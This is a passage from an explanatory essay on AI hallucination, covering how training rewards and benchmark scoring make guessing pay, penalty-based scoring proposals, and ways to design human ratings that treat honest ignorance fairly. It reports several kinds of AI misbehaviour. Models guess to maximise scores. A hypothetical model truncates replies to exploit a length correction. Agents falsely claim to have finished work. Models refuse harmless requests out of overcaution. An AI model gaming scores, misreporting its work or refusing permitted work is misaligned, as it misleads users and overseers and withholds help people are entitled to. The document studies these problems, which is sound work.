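A model may also be unable to detect that it is about to fabricate an answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal activations mostly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether the result is true. When a false answer draws on real associations with the subject, the activations look much like those for a correct answer. Researchers trained models to refuse on 1,000 examples of this kind, but the models refused only 33% of new ones.

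Automatically checked rewards also teach models to guess. In maths and programming, a developer can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code, without a human rater. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so the break-even confidence is 0 and the model maximises its expected reward by always guessing.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured how ordinary training with checked answers affected how often four small models refused problems with no answer. One such problem asks how many words a speech should have but doesn't give its duration. The training reduced refusals by more than 80% in some cases. Afterwards, none of the models refused more than 16% of the unanswerable questions in any of three tests, even though the training prompts had included an instruction to say "I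 don't know" if they didn't know.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, largely solved this for the three larger models. They then refused 70–99% of unanswerable questions, including factual ones, even though all the training problems were math problems. The smallest model improved much less. Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by 5 points or less, but by as much as 10 on one set of competition problems.

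This teaches a model to recognise defective questions, but not its own ignorance. If a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, "I don't know" still earns nothing under Shi and colleagues' reward, so guessing remains the better choice. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by rewarding "I don't know" when the model is uncertain. If that reward is 0.3 and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should guess only when it is more than 30% sure. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

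### How much human ratings matter in 2026

Developers now combine several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three: human feedback, automatic checks, and rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good reply, and a language model judges whether a reply meets each one. Rubrics let developers train models on tasks that have no single correct answer. Such training used to depend on reward models fitted to human choices.

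Some developers need far fewer human ratings because they train models to judge replies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes training the model to judge replies as well as write them, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". A small set can still have a large influence if it determines how the model scores all other replies.

Human preferences can also shape the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses people's choices to learn what a good research report should contain. If those people dislike gaps, the rubric could penalize a report that honestly leaves one.

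Companies don't publish enough about their training to show what share of fabricated answers comes from each cause. When a program can check the answer, human ratings are probably no longer the main reason that models guess, because rewarding only correct answers is enough to make them guess. Ratings probably still matter a good deal for advice, explanations and research, where raters often have nothing to check a reply against and are least likely to notice a fabricated detail.

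## Scoring tests so that admitting ignorance can pay

Like the automatic rewards used in training, most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, encourage guessing because a wrong answer scores 0, the same as "I don't know". Even a random guess at Adam Kalai's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores higher than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. At least one answer must have some chance of being right, so guessing it scores above 0 on average. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

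"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews how ten popular benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine give it no credit, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a "fair" reply that contains fabrications.

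Popular rankings have changed only a little since then. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine benchmarks into one score. Only AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, directly gives credit for leaving a question unanswered, and that credit makes up 5% of the index.

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more tests of fabrication won't solve the problem, because a model that admits ignorance will still score lower on all the other tests than one that guesses. They want to change how the main benchmarks score answers.

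### One test, four scoring rules

They propose adding a confidence target, *t*, to the instructions for each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

With this penalty, the break-even confidence is *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. Setting *t* to 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

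Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and each answers 60 correctly without guessing. Model A replies "I don't know" to the other 40. Model B guesses, getting 8 right and 32 wrong.

| Confidence target | Points lost per error | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −28 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −220 |

With no penalty for errors, Model B ranks first, although its 8 extra correct answers were lucky guesses and it also gave 32 false answers. The ranking reverses once the penalty exceeds a quarter of a point per error, because Model B then loses more points from its 32 errors than it gains from its 8 lucky guesses. A quarter-point penalty corresponds to a confidence target of 0.2, which is the share of Model B's guesses that were right.

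A model that read the instructions could do well under every rule by guessing when the target is 0 and abstaining when it is higher. This is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the target. If the penalty is secret, developers have to choose how cautious to make a model without knowing how it will be scored, and no model will be best for every penalty unless it is always right. Some exams for people, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for errors and explained the rule in advance.

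Running the same test with several targets also shows whether a model can act on its own uncertainty. As the target rises, the model should decline more questions and get fewer of its answers wrong. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Its advantage is that the model never has to state its confidence as a percentage, which can sound unnatural in conversation.

### What a known answer can settle

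Grading against a known answer keeps a judge's preference for detail from affecting the score. If PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, a reply that calls it an investment fund is wrong, even if it names a stock exchange and sounds confident. But language models often do this grading, and Kalai and colleagues warn that these models may sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

Even when the right answer is known, a test's designer must still decide how heavily to penalize a wrong one. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but that harm depends on the question and on who is asking, so Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores the size of an error and the many ways to express doubt. For example, "sometime in autumn" is more useful than "I don't know", but a test that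 requires an exact date may give it no credit.

Many requests have no single correct answer. For a biography, Kalai and colleagues suggest considering how many errors it contains. Artificial Analysis uses a stricter rule in a test of legal work that it developed with the company Harvey. Models read case documents and write memos and similar texts. Three language models judge these texts against 44 to 90 requirements per task. Another language model lists claims that the documents contradict or don't support, and a separate model reviews the list. A single serious fabrication reduces the score for the task to 0.

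This rule discourages a model from adding unnecessary invented details to a memo, because they can make it fail the whole task and can't raise its score. But the main score also requires a memo to meet every requirement. If one requirement calls for a date that the model can't find, leaving the date out also scores 0, so the model loses nothing by making one up. Artificial Analysis also reports a score that allows one or two missed requirements, under which leaving the date out can score higher than inventing one.

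### How current models score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test of the same name, which now has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its net score corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5, because a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds.

Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points, and only four of 40 models had a positive score. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on the revised version.

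Two earlier Claude models show how much the choice of penalty matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Claude Fable 5 but also had a higher hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which include those it answered partially or not at all. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions the model did not get right gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly.

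| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Score if each error costs 1 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Score if each error costs 3 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

The newer model scores higher with no penalty for errors, the same with a penalty of 1, and lower with a penalty of 3. Both models score below 0 with the penalty of 3, so a person for whom errors are that harmful shouldn't rely on either for questions this difficult.

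The hallucination rate can also be misleading because it leaves out right answers. Of the 21 questions in every 100 that Claude Fable 5.2 did not get right, it got about 12 wrong, a hallucination rate of 57%. If it learned the answer to one of the other 9, the rate would rise to 12/20, or 60%, even though it fabricated no more answers than before.

This could even lower the model's overall score on Artificial Analysis' index. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, so one more right answer in a hundred would add 0.10 points. Avoiding hallucinations has a weight of 5%, so a hallucination rate 2.9 percentage points higher would subtract 0.14. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because a right answer always raises it.

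OpenAI and Artificial Analysis have published very different hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives Astra a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI first announced a rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% the same afternoon. The OpenAI and Artificial Analysis rates must measure different things, and neither shows how many questions Astra declined.

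AA-Omniscience tests whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. AbstentionBench uses questions that have no answer, and Nahar and colleagues report that even leading models struggled to abstain appropriately on it. A model needs both abilities, because one that admits it doesn't know the population of a real town may still make up a population for a town that doesn't exist.

### Models that ignore a stated penalty

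A confidence target can change a model's answers during a test only if the model acts on it. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions on school maths, medicine and science. They told the models the penalty for an error, which ranged from 1 to 100 points, and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. Raising the penalty made almost no difference.

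With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that got 90 questions right and 10 wrong would score 90 − 1,000 = −910, while one that answered nothing would score 0. The models may have been far too confident, but that can't fully explain their answers, because some expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then answered anyway. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and others that have since been replaced, so current models may respond better.

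The proposal by Kalai and colleagues could still work despite this result, since developers who want high scores on the new tests would have a reason to train their models to follow the instructions. Without such training, though, adding a sentence to a benchmark or to a chatbot's instructions may achieve little.

### Training with the same penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained models with this kind of scoring, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer gets a reward of 1, "I don't know" gets 0, and a wrong answer gets a fixed penalty. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles in which each character is either a truth-teller or a liar.

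Without a penalty, the model gave wrong answers to about 15% of the puzzles and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%. The model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones, so it had partly learned to tell them apart.

Larger penalties made training less stable. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easier puzzles after 80 training steps, but only 10% by step 300. A developer who had stopped at step 80 would have had an almost useless model. With a penalty of 20, the model eventually declined everything, probably because a model that is often wrong at first quickly learns to avoid the penalty by declining, and once it stops answering, it no longer gets any rewards that could teach it to start again.

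The researchers then trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult maths problems. The last three columns of the table show their results per 100 problems under different penalties.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost 0 | If errors cost 1 | If errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
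| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Each version does best under the penalty it was trained with. A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors, with the loss of only one right answer in a hundred. Raising the penalty to 10 lost about seven more right answers for every further error it prevented, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

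A single model that adjusts to any penalty would be more convenient than a separate model for each. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one with varying penalties and stated the current penalty in the prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did not match the models each trained with a single penalty. Behavioural calibration therefore seems harder to teach than a fixed level of caution, at least to models this small.

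### Declining too much

Training and tests that penalize errors can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. When the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 replied "I don't know", Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again. This raised the share of puzzles it solved from 77.5% to 92.5%, which means it could solve many of the puzzles it had declined.

Nahar and colleagues cite an example from the HalluLens benchmark. On one task about facts, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct fabricated the smallest share of the answers it gave, but it also declined 56.77% of the questions that had an answer. A ranking that ignores declined questions would put it first. On a test of 100 questions, a model could get a perfect score under such a ranking by answering only the question it was surest of.

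The figure of 56.77% alone doesn't show how much the model's caution hurt its score, because a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know. Suppose it declined 57 questions out of 100, and scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes away 1 for an error, and gives 0 for declining. Declining lowered its score by 43 points if it would have got 50 of those questions right and 7 wrong, but raised it by 37 points if it would have got 10 right and 47 wrong. Testers could find out which case is closer to the truth by asking the model for its best guess on every question it declined and grading those guesses separately.

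A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is ambiguous for the same reason. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, but LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8%. A small model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate is weak evidence that a model would be useful.

Some refusals have nothing to do with ignorance. OR-Bench, which measures how often models decline harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones, found large differences between model families. If a medical test counted a refusal to discuss overdoses as an admission of ignorance, an overcautious safety rule would look like good judgement about what the model knows. Users are also much less satisfied with such refusals than with answers.

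### Reporting right, wrong and declined

A report should therefore give the shares of questions that a model got right, got wrong and declined to answer. Readers can then choose their own penalty for wrong answers, *c*, instead of accepting the one built into a single published score, and calculate the share right minus *c* times the share wrong. Somebody writing a pub quiz might set *c* to 0, while a hospital might set it to 9 or more.

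The report should also separate questions that have an answer from those that don't. Suppose two models take a test with 80 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones, such as questions about events that never happened.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right | 60 | 60 |
| Answerable questions: wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Answerable questions: declined | 0 | 20 |
| Unanswerable questions: made up an answer | 0 | 20 |
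| Unanswerable questions: declined | 20 | 0 |

Models C and D each have 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 refusals, so they tie under any penalty. But Model C makes up answers when it doesn't know a real fact, while Model D admits ignorance about real facts but makes up answers to unanswerable questions. They also need different training, because rewarding "I don't know" on unanswerable questions, as Shi and colleagues did, could help Model D, but Model C already declines those.

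Combined totals also depend on the mix of questions. A model that declined everything would score 20% on this test, since declining is the right response to an unanswerable question. If 80% of the questions were unanswerable, the same useless model would score 80%.

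## Designing human ratings that treat honest ignorance fairly

Scoring rules that penalize errors work only when the correct answer is known. Requests for advice or explanations often have no known correct answer, so developers still rely on people's ratings. Raters tend to favour answers that are detailed, agree with them or save them effort, and each of these biases needs a different remedy.

### Asking about accuracy separately

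A single overall rating combines how true, useful and pleasant a reply is. Nahar and colleagues detected people's doubts about fabricated answers only because they asked about accuracy separately.

But a separate question doesn't help raters who lack the knowledge to answer it. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found a "concerning bias" in how these judges rated factual errors. Raters who have to score the accuracy of something they can't check are guessing, so the form should include "I can't tell". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that adding a "don't know" option to surveys changes the answers dramatically. The developer can then send the replies marked "I can't tell" to someone who has a reliable source.

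The form also needs a "not applicable" option for accuracy. Otherwise some raters will give "I don't know" the lowest score because it contains no correct answer, and others will give it the highest because it contains nothing false.

### Adjusting votes for length and style

Developers can estimate how much of a model's success with voters comes from long or attractively formatted replies. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this by adding style to the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. For length alone, the difference becomes

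*d* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) + γ(*l*₁ − *l*₂)/(*l*₁ + *l*₂).

Here *s* is a model's strength, *l* is the length of its reply, and γ measures how much voters favour length. Dividing by the total length makes a 20-word gap count for much more between replies of 20 and 40 words than between replies of 500 and 520. The researchers also included headers, bold text and lists. They estimated everything from the votes and found that length mattered far more than formatting. When they ranked the models by strength alone, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

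Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, made a similar correction to a benchmark in which a language model compares replies. They estimated what a model's win rate would be if its replies were as long as its opponent's. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard replies when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Afterwards, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between the benchmark's rankings and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This is only moderate support for the correction, because Chatbot Arena's voters have their own biases.

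These corrections suit padded answers better than admissions of ignorance. "I don't know" is short because it leaves out the answer, and a length correction can treat that missing content as a matter of style. If one model replies with 5 words and the other with 195, the length term is (5 − 195)/200 = −0.95, close to its minimum of −1. If γ were 0.5, the correction would add about 0.48 to the short reply's log-odds. Technical refusals on Chatbot Arena won about 26% of the votes that were not ties, and this correction would raise that to 36%. But their shortness probably wasn't why they lost, since Pasch found that longer ones did no better.

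A model could exploit this. Dubois and colleagues considered a model that deliberately cuts off its replies to requests it handles badly, so that the statistics attribute the losses to length. They limited the size of the length effect to prevent this. A model that honestly abstains produces the same pattern, because its replies are short where it lacks knowledge.

Li and colleagues mention that words associated with refusal could also be treated as a style feature. This would remove voters' average dislike of refusals from the scores, but it would excuse needless refusals as much as honest ones. It seems better to correct for length only among answers and to report admissions of ignorance separately. The researchers also acknowledge that their analysis is observational, so length may partly reflect quality. Showing voters long and short versions of the same answer at random would measure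 how much length alone affects their votes.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, continues to find new biases and has extended its corrections to the sentiment of replies. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes corrections for favouring the reply on the left and for favouring a model from the same company as the one used earlier in the conversation. These apply to votes from ordinary chats that Arena turns into comparisons. Arena discards skipped votes from these chats, so people with no preference don't affect the result. In October 2026, it also introduced an index that uses records of real work by AI agents to measure failures such as false attribution and "deceptive completion". Such records can reveal a fabrication that the user didn't notice.

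### Recording what raters already believe

Unless a developer knows what raters believed beforehand, it can't tell whether they chose a reply because it agreed with them. Suppose that agreeing with a rater makes a reply 10 percentage points more likely to win, and disagreeing makes it 10 points less likely. If 80% of raters believe a certain falsehood, a fabricated answer that repeats it gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average. If raters are evenly divided, it gains nothing on average. Using questions on which raters disagree therefore reduces the effect of prior belief on the combined ratings, though each rater is still just as biased.

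The effects of raters' existing beliefs cancel out only if agreeing with a made-up answer raises its ratings as much as disagreeing lowers them. The developer can check this by recording raters' beliefs and comparing those who agree with the answer to those who disagree. The form should also let raters say that they have no idea, because those raters' scores show how much people favour a made-up answer when it doesn't confirm something they already believe.

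Asking for a rater's view immediately before showing the reply may also change how they judge it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite research in which people made better decisions if they decided for themselves before seeing an AI's recommendation. Prompting raters to think first may help if the aim is careful judgement, but it makes them less like ordinary users. Edwards and Smith avoided the problem by surveying students' opinions a few weeks before the experiment.

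### Making careful judgement easier or more worthwhile

The simplest way to save raters effort is to give them verified facts. A rater who has a museum's opening hours can recognise a false answer about them in seconds. However, a rater who can see the answer may think the model should have known it, and so judge "I don't know" too harshly. The rating form could also state whether the model had access to that information.

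Developers can also pay raters for accuracy, which made people somewhat more careful in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. The payment should reflect the harm an error would do. For example, raters could gain 10 cents for choosing a correct answer, lose 30 cents for choosing a false one and get nothing for "I don't know". They would then expect to gain money only by choosing answers they are more than 75% sure are correct. With a flat fee, they have no financial reason to prefer "I don't know" to a wild guess.

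Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were correct for 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to choose an ingredient first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

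| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that prompt thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system frequently (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

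The prompts made people rely less on wrong suggestions but did not noticeably improve results across all the meals. Judging from the averages, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when a correct suggestion appeared immediately, but only about 67% when they had to think first. Thinking more apparently also led people to reject some good advice.

The three prompts did not differ significantly, so asking for an answer first was not clearly better than making people wait. Participants found these designs significantly more complex. They also trusted the system less and were less keen to use it, but those drops could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction could choose one that leaves people more exposed to the AI's errors.

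This drawback matters less for raters than for customers, because a company can pay raters to put up with a delay. But the prompts won't make every rater careful. When the AI was wrong, the prompts raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

### Rating a reply after its consequences

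Fabricated answers can get good ratings because they raise people's hopes. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and there is a 30% chance that a certain model has it. The shopper gains 1 by buying a suitable television, loses 1 by buying an unsuitable one, and gets 0 by not buying. If a chatbot falsely claims to know that the model has 8K, the shopper may become 90% sure and expect to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by buying it. The actual average result of buying it is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the chatbot says "I don't know", the shopper doesn't buy and gets 0. The fabricated answer therefore looks better before the purchase, even though the honest reply leads to a better outcome on average.

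*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting ratings after people learn the outcome. Waiting for thousands of real purchases would be slow and could harm people, so the researchers used a language model to simulate the shopper's decision and its result. The simulated outcome depends on the product's real features, not on what the chatbot claimed about them, so the chatbot no longer gets a better rating by raising false hopes.

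The researchers trained one version of a Llama model on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after simulated outcomes. A larger Llama model supplied the ratings for both. They tested the two versions with 200 people, who asked a chatbot about products and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met their requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep the product.

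| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots, although one did its customers more harm than good. The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 shows how much a verified fact can change people's ratings. The benefit of delayed ratings seems to extend beyond shopping. Training on them raised the model's average score on a set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings resulted in a score of 0.43.

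In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so they couldn't find out that a cautious reply had saved them from a bad purchase. A fairer version would tell them whether the product they had turned down was suitable.

Delayed ratings also require an outcome that arrives soon and that people can trace to the reply. They can work for a question about a television's resolution, but people may never discover that a birthday in a school essay was wrong.

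### Trust over repeated use

A single rating can't show how a confident error affects people's later use of an assistant. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* with a 60-round betting game. In each round, players saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then found out if they were right. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

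One group of players saw an AI whose confidence was well calibrated throughout, while another saw it give five wrong answers with high confidence in rounds 11 to 15. The first group bet 7 cents on average and the second bet 5 cents. The second group's bets stayed lower long after the AI had become reliable again, and its players also became worse at judging when the AI was right.

In a version that varied the number of confident errors, one error reduced bets by about half a cent, which could be chance, but players who saw more errors won less. From round 19 on, players won an average of 207 cents if they had seen no such errors, 158 cents after five and 118 cents after nine. Errors in one subject also reduced trust in the other. When the AI was confidently wrong only about maths or only about trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and 0.53 cents on the other.

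Too little confidence also reduced players' earnings. After five right answers that the AI had marked as doubtful, players won 4.2 cents per round, compared with 4.0 after five confident errors and 5.2 after neither. Players lowered their bets less than they did after confident errors, but their earnings fell almost as much. A model that says "I don't know" when it could have answered correctly could cause a similar loss.

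The bets are an imperfect measure of trust, because a player certain that the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents against it. A low bet shows that the player was unsure how to read the AI, which isn't quite the same as distrusting it. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers, adds that someone can trust an AI aid in general but hesitate to rely on it in an especially uncertain situation. Long-term studies should therefore record what people do as well as how much trust they report.

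Researchers could test how people respond to honest ignorance over time by giving them two assistants for several weeks. Both would answer the same questions correctly, but one would make up an answer whenever the other said "I don't know". Participants would see the correct answer after some of the questions and could switch assistants at any time. If confident errors cause a lasting loss of trust, more people should switch to the honest assistant as the weeks pass.

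### Giving ignorance a fair wording

A fair test of honest ignorance needs a more helpful reply than the curt refusals in Nahar and colleagues' study. The reply could be as long as the fabricated answer, give a reason, say what the model does know, and suggest a next step. For PGGB, it might be, "I don't know what PGGB stands for. Several organisations could use those letters. If you tell me where you saw them, I can help you narrow it down." Researchers should test several such wordings.

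Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) show in *I'm Not Sure, But* how much the wording of hedged answers can matter. They asked 404 people eight yes/no medical questions, which participants could research however they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong. One group saw plain answers. For another group, half of the answers expressed first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". A third group saw impersonal doubt instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems...".

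| Answers shown | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Intention to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.2% | – |
| Plain | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person doubt significantly improved accuracy but made people less willing to use the system. A developer who asked only "Would you use this again?" would therefore prefer the plain version, even though it led to more mistakes. Trustworthiness ratings hardly differed, at 3.90 for plain answers and 3.86 with first-person doubt, so a developer who asked about trust instead would see little sign that admitting doubt lowered ratings.

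Impersonal doubt did not reduce people's willingness to use the system, but it improved accuracy less than first-person doubt did, and that improvement could be due to chance. Of the participants who saw impersonal doubt, 7.4% attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 20.7% for first-person doubt. A company that optimised for popularity might therefore train its model to attribute doubt to the evidence rather than to its own limitations.

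The researchers added doubt at random, so it didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It still made them more careful, and people who saw first-person doubt reported searching the web more often for the doubtful answers (34%) than for the others (23%). Doubt that appeared mainly on wrong answers might help more. But even with doubt, people who had the AI did much worse than people without it on the questions the AI got wrong.

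Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models express doubt only where they have it. For example, a biography could state someone's profession plainly and mark the date of birth as uncertain. A model's words should match its internal uncertainty, so DeepSeek-V3 should have expressed doubt about Adam Kalai's birthday, for which it gave three different dates.

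The proposal is meant to preserve useful information that a more cautious model would withhold. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with a realistic ability to recognise its errors had to discard 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. If the model expressed suitable doubt instead of withholding answers, the user would still receive those right answers.

One objection to the paper's proposal is that users want decisive answers and see constant hedging as incompetence. The paper's answer is that the proposal covers factual claims, not creative writing, and that flagging a specific date or line of code need not get in the user's way. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits the votes on Chatbot Arena, where disclaimers hurt a response's ratings far less than refusals did.

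Raters should reward doubt only when it is about details that are wrong. Suppose a biography contains ten details, two of them wrong. Marking only those two as uncertain is very helpful, but if the model marks all ten, the reader can't tell which to check. Raters therefore need verified facts to count how many wrong details the model marked and how many correct ones it marked needlessly. A model that is confidently wrong will still mislead people, since it has no doubt to express.

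### Whose preference should count

Even with better ratings, developers must still decide whether to follow the choice people make in the moment, the principle they state, or their judgement after checking. These can conflict. In the study by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, for example, participants insisted on accuracy but mostly chose the false reply.

A rater's choice may not reflect any lasting preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often give ratings without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever stands out. They distinguish these cases from faulty measurement, such as a rater misunderstanding the task, and from genuine preferences. One person rated the same greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded one.

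In one collection of harm ratings, excluding the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results, but some of the difference may come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether excluding inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

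Many preferences are real, particularly when one reply is clearly better. A real preference should persist over time, survive a change of wording and predict what the person does. Researchers have not applied all three tests to people's choices between false replies and admissions of ignorance. They could show people some of the same pairs a week later, reword the admission, and check whether people act on the reply they chose.

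Stated principles are more considered, but people can say that a chatbot should never give a false answer without imagining how they'd feel after five replies of "I don't know". Judgement after checking uses the most information, but a single outcome can mislead because a reckless guess looks wise when it happens to be right. People should therefore judge how a model usually answers over many questions.

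There is a serious case against overriding users' choices. Users know their own purposes better than a developer does, and someone preparing for a pub quiz may reasonably want guesses. A developer could also justify almost anything by claiming that users would want it "if they were better informed". Shops let adults buy junk food, and it isn't obvious that chatbot developers should be stricter.

This argument supports giving people guesses when they ask for them, but not hiding that they are guesses, because people can't choose to take a risk they don't know about. Developers could let users decide how sure the model must be before it answers, and have it label anything less certain. Raters, unlike users, are also choosing for other people, so giving more weight to the judgements raters make after checking answers doesn't override any user's choice.

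### A worked design

An experiment could test how prior belief and the effort of checking affect people's reactions to honest ignorance. It would cross three factors: whether the reply fits the participant's belief, whether checking is easy or hard, and whether the reply is correct, fabricated or "I don't know".

A week before the experiment, participants answer about 40 yes/no questions on which people disagree, such as whether a certain houseplant is safe for cats. They also say how sure they are. The researchers choose 12 questions for each person, six that the person got right and six that they got wrong, and assign the replies at random within each six:

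| Reply | Participant's belief is right | Participant's belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Fits (2 questions) | Clashes (2 questions) |
| Fabricated answer | Clashes (2 questions) | Fits (2 questions) |
| "I don't know" | Neither (2 questions) | Neither (2 questions) |

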